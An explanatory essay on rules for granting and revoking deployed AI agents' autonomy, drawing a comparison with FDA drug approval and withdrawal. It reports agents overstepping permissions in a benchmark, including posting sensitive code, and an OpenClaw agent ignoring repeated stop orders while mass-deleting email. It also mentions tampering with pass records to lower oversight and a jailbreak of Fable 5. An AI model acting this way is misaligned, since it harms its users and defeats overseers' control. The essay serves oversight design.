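# Asymmetric rules for granting and revoking the autonomy of deployed AI agents

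## What is being granted and revoked, and why drugs are the comparison

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, changing files or issuing refunds. An organisation that deploys one limits what it may do without asking a person, and adjusts those limits with experience. Under one popular, asymmetric rule, the agent's authority shrinks automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold but grows only when a person decides it should. Whether this rule is good depends on how often each kind of decision goes wrong and how serious the mistakes are. The record on both points is short for agents but long for medicines, because drug regulators have spent decades approving products on early evidence, watching for harm and withdrawing some of them.

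### Tiers, grants and revocations

An online shop might deploy a customer-service agent that at first reads complaints, checks orders and drafts refunds, which an employee sends or discards. After some weeks the shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to $50 by itself, and later up to $500, while larger refunds still go to an employee. Each arrangement is an autonomy level, or tier, which is a defined set of actions and the human checks that apply to them. Moving the agent from drafts to $50 refunds is a grant, a decision that widens what it may do without asking. A revocation removes some or all of that authority. It may be a demotion, which lowers the agent by one tier, such as from $500 back to $50, or it may switch off the refund tool.

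An agent's tier reflects how much it is allowed to do without supervision, not how skilled it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice developers make separately from capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil applies this idea by rating each agent's capability and permission separately on five-point scales. One of the company's systems finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and runs a repair job. Reviewers judged it capable of doing this without supervision of each step, but a human supervisor still approves consequential repairs because a badly chosen one can corrupt the data downstream. The company can also demote the system to giving advice, and promote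 it again, without reassessing its abilities, so it can revoke autonomy when circumstances change as well as when the agent is at fault.

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator. The employee handles the complaint, and the agent looks up an order or suggests wording on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and the user offers preferences and feedback but may have no way to take control directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires a signature. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read logs but whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

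The scale is useful but rather coarse for refunds. An employee who approves refunds above a cap has the same role whether the cap is $50 or $500, but the higher cap puts ten times as much money at risk in a single mistake. Much of what organisations grant and revoke lies within a single level.

### Who decides, and on how much evidence

A person or a piece of software can make each decision, which gives four possible rules. In the shop they might look like this:

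| Rule | Grant | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric rule | A manager raises the cap | Software lowers it when customers dispute more than 2% of a week's refunds |
| Human judgement both ways | A manager raises the cap | A manager lowers it after looking at the disputed cases |
| Automatic both ways | Software raises the cap after 1,000 undisputed refunds | Software lowers it when disputes pass 2% |
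| Asymmetric rule reversed | Software raises the cap after 1,000 undisputed refunds | A manager lowers it after noticing a problem |

The 2% line is a trigger, a measured condition that revokes authority without waiting for a person to act. The reversed rule has little advantage, since authority would grow unattended and shrink only when somebody noticed the damage. A shop could still end up with it unintentionally by raising limits on a schedule and giving nobody the job of lowering them. The table omits an alternative to the asymmetric rule, in which a grant expires after, say, ninety days unless a manager renews it. Authority can then end without any evidence of harm.

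The shop can make two kinds of error at each threshold. When it considers a grant, it may raise the cap for an agent that goes on to pay fraudsters, or it may hold back an agent that would have handled small refunds well, so employees keep checking its work unnecessarily. When it considers a revocation, it may take authority from an agent that was working acceptably (a false revocation) or leave authority with an agent that is doing harm (a missed revocation).

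Moving a threshold mostly reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. Suppose the agent issues 200 refunds a week, a good agent draws disputes on 1% of them and a bad one on 3%, and disputes arise independently. If the shop demotes the agent when disputes exceed 2%, a good agent loses its tier by chance in about 5% of weeks, and a bad one keeps its tier in about 28%. Lowering the trigger to 1% cuts the bad agent's figure to 6% but raises the good agent's to 32%. To reduce both error rates, the shop needs more refunds per decision or a measure that tracks bad refunds more closely than disputes do.

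A rule for granting and revoking autonomy can be asymmetric in who decides or in how much evidence or time each decision requires, and it can have either asymmetry without the other. If a manager makes both decisions, but demotes an agent after one serious complaint and promotes it only after three months of clean records, the rule is asymmetric in evidence but not in who decides. The same is true if software makes both decisions, removing an agent's tier when disputes rise above 2% and restoring it only when they fall below 1%. This rule has hysteresis, a higher bar for regaining a tier than for keeping it, which stops the agent from flipping back and forth. A shop can also follow the asymmetric rule about who decides and still be quick to grant and slow to revoke, if a manager raises the cap after glancing at a chart while the automatic trigger for lowering it waits for a full quarter of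 data.

### The life of a drug

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. According to the paper, the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the U.S. federal government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them, but gave it no veto over new ones. The law began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962.

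A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people. The agency has 30 days to review the plan and can impose a clinical hold, for instance if the trial would expose participants to unreasonable risk. FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes how the trials then grow in stages. Phase 1 takes 20 to 100 people and several months, Phase 2 up to several hundred people and as long as two years, and Phase 3 from 300 to 3,000 people and one to four years. About 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3, so only 6 to 7% get through all three. To win approval, the company needs "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and the agency must also find that its benefits outweigh its risks. For decades the FDA took substantial evidence to mean at least two rigorous studies, the second to check that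 the first result was not due to chance. In February 2026 its leaders made one study the default, though roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had already relied on a single study, according to the Associated Press article *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026). The agency's June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains how one trial plus confirmatory evidence can meet the legal standard, which has not changed.

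Since 1992, the FDA has offered a faster route, accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious diseases with no good treatment. The company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about, such as longer life, provided the measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, it must run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit exists. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), another draft guidance, warns that patients may bear the risks of a drug that turns out not to help them, and that smaller or shorter trials may reveal less about rare or delayed harms. Companies must report on their confirmatory trials about every 180 days, and the FDA may require a trial to be under way before it grants approval. The shop relies on a surrogate if it raises the agent's cap because employees accepted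 98% of its drafts unedited, since the employees may have read the drafts carefully or just clicked to accept them. An audit of the refunds that the agent later issues would be the confirmatory trial.

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and companies send the FDA reports of suspected side effects. In March 2026 the FDA moved these reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The agency screens them for safety signals, which are patterns suggesting that a drug may cause harm. A single report is weak evidence. The FDA warns users that the database contains duplicates and incomplete entries, and that a report does not establish that the drug caused the event. Patients taking a drug are often already ill, and some would have had the reported heart attack or rash anyway.

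Withdrawal is the last stage, and most drugs never reach it. The FDA may use an expedited procedure to withdraw an accelerated approval on four grounds: the company has not pursued its confirmatory trial with due diligence, the trial has failed to verify the benefit, other evidence shows that the drug has not proved safe or effective, or the company has spread false or misleading promotional material. Even the expedited procedure has many steps. The agency gives notice and an explanation, takes public comments, and offers the company a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate. The procedure also provides for consulting an advisory committee, and the final decision must respond to the comments. Pepaxto was the first drug to lose its approval under the current form of this procedure, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024).

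### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Whoever approves a drug or grants an agent autonomy must decide before the rarest harms have had much chance to appear. Suppose a drug injures one patient in 10,000. The probability that a trial of 3,000 people shows no such injury is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. Likewise, if an agent makes a disastrous error in one refund in 10,000, a shop that checks 3,000 of its drafted refunds has about a 74% chance of seeing no such error. The evidence also tends to come from the party that wants approval, whether that is the drug company or the team that built the agent. And the agent may not have caused the problem behind a customer's complaint about a refund, just as a drug may not have caused a reported side effect.

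Under the FDA's June draft guidance, how strong a trial's statistical result must be depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial began, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). When drugs are unlikely to work, requiring only a single trial at the usual significance level may let through too many ineffective ones. A weaker result may be enough if there is already strong evidence for the drug. By the same reasoning, an agent that has already handled refunds well for a similar shop may need less new evidence to be granted autonomy, as long as it is the same agent.

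That condition is hard to meet for AI agents. A drug regulator can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI offers no such stable unit. Downstream developers and users can retrain a model or wrap it in new software, and either change can alter its risks. It then becomes unclear when the modified system counts as a new one and whether old findings still apply to it. The shop faces this problem with every model update. Six months of refunds handled without problems under the old model are weaker evidence about the new one, even if the agent's name and instructions stay the same. Feng and colleagues propose a strict remedy in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or surroundings could void the certificate until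 the developer renewed it, with a quicker procedure for minor updates.

Carpenter and Ezell's other main doubt concerns how well the harms are understood. Reviewers of a new drug know most of the places to look for harm, especially the liver, and have decades of statistics on what damage there leads to. No comparable list exists for the most advanced AI models, and people can name some harms without being able to assign them reliable probabilities. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults, tends to cover only what the testers have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better during testing than in use.

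Carpenter and Ezell were writing about government licensing of general-purpose models, whereas a refund agent has a much narrower job. A group of experts convened by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, concluded that the FDA's approach translates most directly to particular applications, where testers can check safety and usefulness for a known purpose, and much less well to the underlying base models. The shop can list most of the ways a refund can go wrong, but its list would be far less complete if the agent could also read customers' email and edit company files. Carpenter and Ezell count enforcement among the greatest obstacles to licensing AI. It is a smaller problem inside one organisation, because the shop owns the logs and already knows which agents exist and who runs them. The shop may still know little about the model it rents, which Carpenter and Ezell identify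 as a weakness of deployers generally.

The two cases differ most in revocation. According to the AI Now Institute's experts, the FDA's ability to act falls sharply once a product is on the market. The shop can cancel its agent's access to the refund tool in seconds. It can also revoke one task at a time, stopping refunds above $50 while the agent keeps answering questions about deliveries. It may need to act that quickly, since an agent can issue hundreds of bad refunds before anyone reads the first complaint.

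People also make the decisions to approve and withdraw drugs. No number of reports automatically takes a drug off the market, so the drug record is most directly relevant to the asymmetry in how little evidence and time the FDA has accepted for an early approval and how much it has needed for a withdrawal. The record is only indirectly relevant to automatic revocation, through safety signals, which are the closest thing drug regulation has to triggers. The most relevant measure of those signals is their precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem.

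## The case for automatic revocation and human-reviewed grants

Several published schemes for managing AI agents follow the asymmetric rule or something close to it. The newsletter writer shyanming states it most plainly in *Earned, Not Configured*, arguing that a person should approve each promotion, slowly and on evidence, while demotion should be fast and automatic, with a review afterwards. The organisation first sets a ceiling, the most autonomy ever allowed for a type of action, and the agent's record then determines its level below that ceiling. Software may nominate the agent for promotion after enough clean runs, but a named person decides and writes down why.

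*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, names its levels of autonomy after job titles. An Intern agent only reads and reports, a Junior recommends actions for approval, a Senior acts and then notifies people, and a Principal works alone within its domain. A Senior's listed uses include refunds within a limit. To become a Senior, an agent must spend at least four weeks as a Junior with accuracy above 95% and no critical incidents. It must also pass security tests, show a return on investment, and get approval from its technical owner, its business owner and the security team. Losing the top level takes much less, since any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

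*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, requires an agent to wait three, five or eight work cycles before promotion, depending on the tier. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, or once the error rate has exceeded its limit for two cycles in a row. Any team member can also order a demotion without formal approval, so people have a role in both promotion and demotion. Regardless of the agent's conduct, the team must demote it when too few people are available to check its work. A shop following this rule would demote its refund agent while the employee who audits refunds was on leave.

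### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most exact version of the rule. The agent has a separate tier for each skill, so it could answer delivery questions alone while employees still approved its refunds. It starts each new skill at Pre-L0, where it studies how people do the work and produces nothing. At L0 it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At L1 its outputs are meant for real use, but a person approves each one before it takes effect. At L2 the agent acts alone under continuous monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions.

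The move from Pre-L0 to L0 needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Later promotions also depend on the correction rate, ρ, which Weber and Taneja calculate over a window W of consecutive outputs for one skill:

ρ(W) = outputs in W that needed a human correction ÷ all outputs in W

The agent moves up a tier if and only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
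- The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr.
- If the organisation has a validated tool for scoring quality, at least a share p of the outputs in the window reach an acceptable score.
- A person has authorised the promotion and the system has recorded it.

Software lowers the agent's tier without human involvement when the correction rate exceeds a demotion limit, or when the agent's inputs differ too much from those it has handled before. Weber and Taneja use a rate instead of single errors so that ordinary noise does not make the tier flip back and forth. To regain a tier, the agent must meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation.

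Weber and Taneja specify the three-window comparison but leave the other thresholds to whoever deploys the agent. Suppose the shop treats refunds of up to $50 as one skill and larger refunds as another, since L2 doesn't distinguish between amounts. Each window covers one week of small refunds, 200 in total. The promotion limit is 2%, the demotion limit is 3%, and the shop has no scoring tool. The agent starts at L1.

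| Week | Corrections in 200 refunds | Correction rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6% | Employees approve every refund |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5% | No change |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5% | No change |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5% | The manager authorises L2 |
| 5 to 8 | 2 each week | 1% | The agent issues refunds alone |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5% | Software returns the agent to L1 |
| 10 and 11 | 2 each week | 1% | The agent does not qualify for L2 |
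| 12 | 2 | 1% | The agent qualifies, if the manager authorises it |
| 13 | 2 | 1% | The agent no longer qualifies |

In week 9 a courier changes its tracking codes, and the agent starts refunding parcels that are merely late. Weber and Taneja allow rolling windows for monitoring, so the software demotes the agent at the seventh correction among the latest 200 refunds instead of waiting for the end of the week. If employees catch each mistake straight away, the shop has lost at most $350 by then. But at L2 nobody approves refunds in advance, so corrections have to come from audits or customer disputes. These may arrive days later, and until then the software counts the bad refunds as good.

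The shop fixes the tracking problem by week 10, but the agent cannot regain its tier until week 12, assuming that windows keep counting through a demotion. Its rate in weeks 10 and 11 is 1%, the same as in weeks 7 and 8, so it fails the improvement condition. It passes in week 12, when the comparison is with the bad week. If the manager is away that week, the agent misses its chance. The same condition would bar an agent that had never needed a correction, because its rate could not fall below zero. Requiring improvement makes sense while an agent is learning, but the shop would do better to drop the requirement once the rate is well below the limit.

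Weber and Taneja's pilot tested output quality, not the rule for promotion and demotion. They gave a language model 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, using material on how one profession works, and had a second model score the answers on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 with plain retrieval from the material and 0.957 after they distilled the material into guidance on method and style. On an unfamiliar topic the average fell only to 0.930, but the score for actionability, meaning a clear and realistic next step, was just 0.770. Switching to a method that combines several candidate answers brought the average back to 0.957. The pilot had no significance tests and no human scores to check the second model's scores against. A trigger set at an average of 0.90 would have missed the problem with actionability.

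### Zagarella's control law

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a different asymmetry, in which an agent loses authority quickly and regains it slowly, but no person has to make either decision. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027.

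The control law adjusts how much oversight a class of actions requires. The levels range from letting the agent act alone, through having it draft actions for a person to confirm, to blocking actions until a person authorises them. When the agent's work fails a check, the required oversight rises by one level, and Zagarella forbids any delay or smoothing. It may fall by one level only after the pass rate has stayed above an upper threshold for a set number of evaluation cycles. The draft also includes a lower threshold, and the oversight level stays the same while the pass rate is between the two. This fits poorly with the rule that a single failure raises oversight, because one failure in a hundred checks might leave the pass rate well above the lower threshold. The trace below uses the single-failure rule.

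Suppose software checks each refund against the order just after the agent issues it. Every evening the shop calculates the pass rate over the latest 100 refunds. The rate must stay above the upper threshold of 98% for five evenings before the agent can issue refunds alone again. On Monday morning the agent's seventeenth refund of the week exceeds what the customer paid. The check fails, and the eighteenth refund waits for an employee to confirm it. If nothing else goes wrong, the pass rate is at least 99% each evening through Friday, and the agent issues refunds alone again the following Monday without a manager's decision. By then employees have confirmed the week's other 183 refunds. A second failure on Tuesday would have raised the oversight another level and lowered that evening's rate to 98%, which would have restarted the count.

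Under the Digital Apprentice limits above, the agent would not have lost its tier over one bad refund in 200. Zagarella's law is far stricter. A good agent that fails 1% of checks would have about an 87% chance of failing at least once in a week of 200 refunds.

The draft says that oversight "MAY" decrease after sustained success, so an organization that required a manager's signature before reducing it would be following the asymmetric rule. Without the signature, the scheme is much like one from AWS, which demotes agents immediately but requires a sustained score to promote them.

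### Why revocation should not wait for a person

The main argument for automatic revocation is speed. If a shop's agent issues a wrongful $50 refund every ten seconds, the shop loses $18,000 an hour. It loses $36,000 if a manager needs two hours to see an alert, read the cases and act, but only $350 if an automatic trigger stops the agent at the seventh detected error. The Cloud Security Alliance, which also describes agents as acting "at machine speed", calls in its framework for an automatic halt after repeated failures and a manual kill switch that works in under a second.

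An unnecessary pause, by contrast, usually does little harm. Zagarella justifies the fast fall by arguing that missing a safety event is typically much worse than some extra oversight. If the refund agent is demoted, refunds can continue with an employee approving them. At two minutes each, 200 approvals a week take less than seven hours. The argument is weaker for agents whose work cannot wait. The Cloud Security Alliance lists responding to security incidents among the uses for a Principal agent, and demoting such an agent during an attack could leave the organisation less safe.

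The third argument is that managers may be reluctant to demote an agent, because doing so gives colleagues more work and may mean admitting that an earlier decision was wrong. Bara observes that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more, and wants demotion to be a routine decision without stigma. An automatic trigger spares managers the decision, because the organisation sets the threshold before anyone has a reason to defend a particular agent.

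These arguments apply less strongly to grants. If a good agent waits another week for promotion, the shop's employees lose some time, but no customer is harmed. A grant also tends to extend authority beyond what the record covers. Fraudsters who ignored an agent with a $50 limit may target one with a $500 limit, and a manager can consider that risk even though the correction rate doesn't reflect it. Requiring a manager's signature also gives some protection against tampering. Zagarella warns that an attacker who can insert false passes into the record can obtain an unearned reduction in oversight, and a manager at least has a chance to notice.

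Good work is also weak evidence that an agent will stay within its limits. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark that Zhiping Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. They gave agents everyday tasks in which both authorised and unauthorised actions were possible. In one of the cases on which the tasks were based, an agent with permission to read a developer forum posted there under the user's name and published sensitive code. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software, and was uncorrelated with how often each combination completed its tasks. The researchers chose situations likely to lead agents to overstep, so the figures do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. But they suggest that whoever reviews a grant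 should check whether the agent did anything without permission, separately from how well it did its tasks.

### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, after connecting it to her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to fit the model's working memory. Compaction dropped her instruction, and the agent began deleting old messages in bulk.

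A screenshot of the conversation shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent is doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it continues to run commands. She could not stop it from her phone. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she ran to the computer and killed its processes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

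The case supports automatic revocation only in part. Yue noticed the problem within minutes and immediately told the agent to stop, so neither inattention nor timidity explains the damage. Her orders failed because they were messages, which the agent could disregard. An automatic trigger that sent the same messages might have failed too. An email tool that blocked further deletions after ten unapproved ones would have limited the loss to ten emails, whatever the agent did. The approval requirement had the same defect as her orders, because it was only an instruction and the agent was always technically able to delete mail without approval.

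The case also counts against putting too much faith in human grants. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Yue said the agent had "gained" her "trust" by working well on unimportant email. She had tried it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox before using it on the real one, which she later called a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The toy inbox had never triggered the compaction that caused the failure, so weeks of success on it were weak evidence that the agent would work safely on the real one. A formal authorisation would have helped only if it had made someone ask how the two inboxes differed.

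Even a revocation that the agent cannot ignore may come too late to stop actions already approved. Suppose the shop lowers the cap from $500 to $50 while thirty approved refunds of $200 are waiting in the payment queue. Unless something checks them again, the shop will still pay out $6,000. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses this by numbering each state of an agent's authority. Every approval carries the number in force when the system issued it, and a checkpoint just before the action takes effect rejects any approval with an old number. In a simulated trading system, the method stopped outdated orders before they reached the broker.

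### Weaknesses the authors admit

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking carefully. This ambiguity weakens automatic demotion as well as promotion, because both depend on the same rate. They recommend monitoring the reviewers with seeded checks, in which the organisation plants known errors and counts how many the reviewers catch.

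In week 4 of the example, employees corrected three of 200 refunds, or 1.5%, and the agent qualified for promotion. Suppose the shop had also planted 20 faulty drafts that week and employees had caught only ten. If they miss real errors equally often, the agent's true error rate was about 3%, above the promotion limit of 2%. Twenty is a small sample, so the employees' real catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, but even at 70% the agent's error rate would have been slightly over the limit. Bara also recommends planting errors, but expects that teams may drop such checks first when they are under pressure and need them most.

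The Cloud Security Alliance names approval fatigue as a risk for Junior agents, but its criteria for promotion to Senior don't clearly separate approval from accuracy. They define the 95% requirement as accuracy in one place and as the share of recommendations that people accept in another. In its one example from practice, an unnamed healthcare IT team reports that people approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations without changes, but not how many of those recommendations were right.

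Recovery from a false alarm is a weak point of Zagarella's law. After one mistaken check, a good agent can lose its autonomy for an unreasonably long time if the required run of good results is too long, but a run that is too short lets an agent regain authority without proving much. Zagarella advises setting the length according to how serious an error would be, but suggests no values. Bara describes HAIF's thresholds as reasoned estimates that still need calibration, and has not tested the framework in the field.

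Bara also concedes that agents will sometimes produce work that no available person can check. Bara then allows automated tests or formal proofs instead, and prefers them to a human review done only for show. If the work can't be verified by any means, Bara would not delegate the task at that tier.

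## The case for human judgement in both directions

The case for automatic revocation rests on the assumption that an unnecessary pause causes little disruption. People who want a manager to decide demotions as well as promotions dispute this, because people come to rely on an agent that works well. Approving 200 refunds a week takes an employee less than seven hours. But suppose the shop has grown to 5,000 refunds a week and moved its refund staff to other jobs. A demotion would then create about 167 hours of work a week, enough for four full-time employees, and customers would wait for their money until the shop found people to do it.

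A badly chosen trigger could often demote good agents. If a good agent exceeded the 2% trigger by chance in about 5% of weeks, it would lose its tier two or three times a year, and a shop with twenty such agents would see about one false revocation a week. A manager who read the disputed cases could often tell whether the agent was at fault. If a bank failure had delayed payments, for instance, customers might dispute refunds that the agent had issued correctly. The manager could also choose a narrower remedy than demotion, such as having an employee approve refunds for one courier's parcels.

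Someone should also have to answer for the decision. When a manager lowers the cap, the employees who take over the work can ask the manager why, and the manager can reverse the decision. If software lowers it, they can only ask whoever set the threshold, who may have done so a year earlier and for a different agent. This argument is weaker than the others because an organisation can put a named person in charge of each trigger.

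### A project that rejected automatic demotion

*ADR-0009* (2026), a design record accepted on May 12, rejects automatic demotion for codewizard-sherpa, a small project in which AI proposes changes to software. The project assigns each class of tasks to a tier, such as bronze or silver, based on results from a set of test cases. An earlier design document had called demotion "automatic" when a fault that the tests had missed appeared in live use. The fault would become a new test case, and the tier would drop if the recalculated score, after an allowance for statistical uncertainty, fell below the threshold. The developers realised that "automatic" could mean either that software lowers the tier or that it only recommends doing so, and they chose the recommendation.

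Their main reason was an existing rule that "humans always merge", meaning that only a person may accept a change into the code. Moving a class of tasks from silver to bronze would downgrade many proposed changes already in progress, and they thought software shouldn't make a decision that mattered so much to operators and customers. A tier now changes in either direction only when a person edits the file that lists the tiers, the file's designated owners approve the edit, and someone documents the evidence. The developers also considered letting software demote after a set number of days unless an operator objected, but rejected that too, partly because the operator might be on vacation.

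The developers accept that waiting for a human decision can delay a demotion. A fault that enters the tests on Tuesday may lead to a recommendation that nobody acts on until Thursday, and in the meantime the system keeps working at the higher tier. The wait could be longer, because the developers have not settled how often the system will turn live faults into test cases. They also warn that any future dashboard must display recommended demotions as prominently as recommended promotions, or people will overlook them.

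The cost of two days depends on how quickly an agent can do harm. If the shop's agent issues 200 refunds of $50 a week and 4.5% are wrong, two days cost about $130. If it issues a wrongful $50 refund every ten seconds, two days cost $864,000. The codewizard-sherpa system is closer to the first case, because a person still has to merge each change. Its developers' choice is reasonable for an agent whose work people already check, but it would be dangerous for one whose actions take effect immediately.

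### Hearings and imminent hazard

American drug law has long required a person and a procedure to revoke an approval. The eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* requires the FDA to notify the company and offer it a hearing before withdrawing an approval. The agency may ask the company to waive the hearing and remove the drug voluntarily. If the company refuses, it can usually keep selling the drug while the proceedings continue, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Vaccine Suspension* (2025). The FDA took more than four times as long to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, as to approve it, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*.

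The law makes an exception for emergencies. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary may suspend an approval immediately and offer the company an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the head of the FDA.

In a lawsuit over the abortion drug mifepristone, a judge asked what else the FDA could do quickly if it found a safety problem. FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) replied that the agency has no other interim orders. If a company resists a new warning on a drug's label, the formal steps can take about 90 days: 30 for the company's response, 30 for discussions, 15 for the FDA to issue an order and 15 for the company to comply. The agency therefore often relies on public warnings and requests. In April 2020, for example, it asked manufacturers to withdraw the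 heartburn drug ranitidine.

The first emergency suspension, in 1977, was of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. An FDA advisory committee had unanimously recommended its removal in October 1976. In April 1977 a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned for an immediate suspension. The FDA held a public hearing, reanalysed the data and estimated that the drug would kill between 4 and 60 patients a month. Ordinary withdrawal proceedings could take another six to twelve months, during which 10 to 700 people might die.

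The Secretary suspended the approval on July 25, using these criteria:

- How severe the harm could be while ordinary proceedings ran their course.
- How likely that harm was.
- What risk patients would face if they suddenly lost the drug, given the other treatments available.
- How likely the ordinary proceedings were to end in withdrawal anyway.
- Whether some other measure could protect the public.

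Because of the risk to existing patients, the Secretary allowed 90 days for general sales to end and arranged a limited supply for the few people for whom the benefits outweighed the danger. Seven doctors and six patients sued, but in *Memorandum and Order*, District Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. The judge held that an imminent hazard did not have to be a crisis, as long as serious harm was substantially likely before ordinary proceedings could finish. The patients' loss of their treatment gave Corcoran "the greatest concern", but the judge concluded that the possible deaths outweighed it.

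A manager could ask nearly the same questions before demoting an agent. A simple error-rate trigger would leave out most of them, including what happens to the people who depend on the agent. But careful judgement took three months, from the petition to the order, and at the FDA's estimated rate about 12 to 185 patients would have died in that time.

The Health Research Group later sought the same action against two anti-inflammatory drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, citing English data that showed 25.3 deaths from blood disorders per million users. The FDA adjusted for differences between the English and American populations and reached a best estimate of 16 per million. Margaret Heckler, then the Secretary, compared this with about 20 deaths per million for penicillin and 60 to 1,000 for phenformin. She rejected the petition and called for stricter labels instead, according to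 Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. A trigger set at penicillin's rate would have fired on the original figure but not on the adjusted one. Heckler took seven months to decide, and Norway reviewed the same drugs and banned them.

Suspensions have remained rare. In August 2025 the FDA used a similar power over vaccines to suspend the licence of Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. The agency acted one day after the manufacturer failed to indicate that it would stop distribution voluntarily, but the agency's timeline of the safety signal began four months earlier.

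### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the U.S. government suspended access to two AI models within about a day of receiving a warning. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 was only for a small group of trusted cyberdefence partners and had fewer safeguards. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

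On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic then received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details.

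The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, News Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

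Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Other reports mentioned a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

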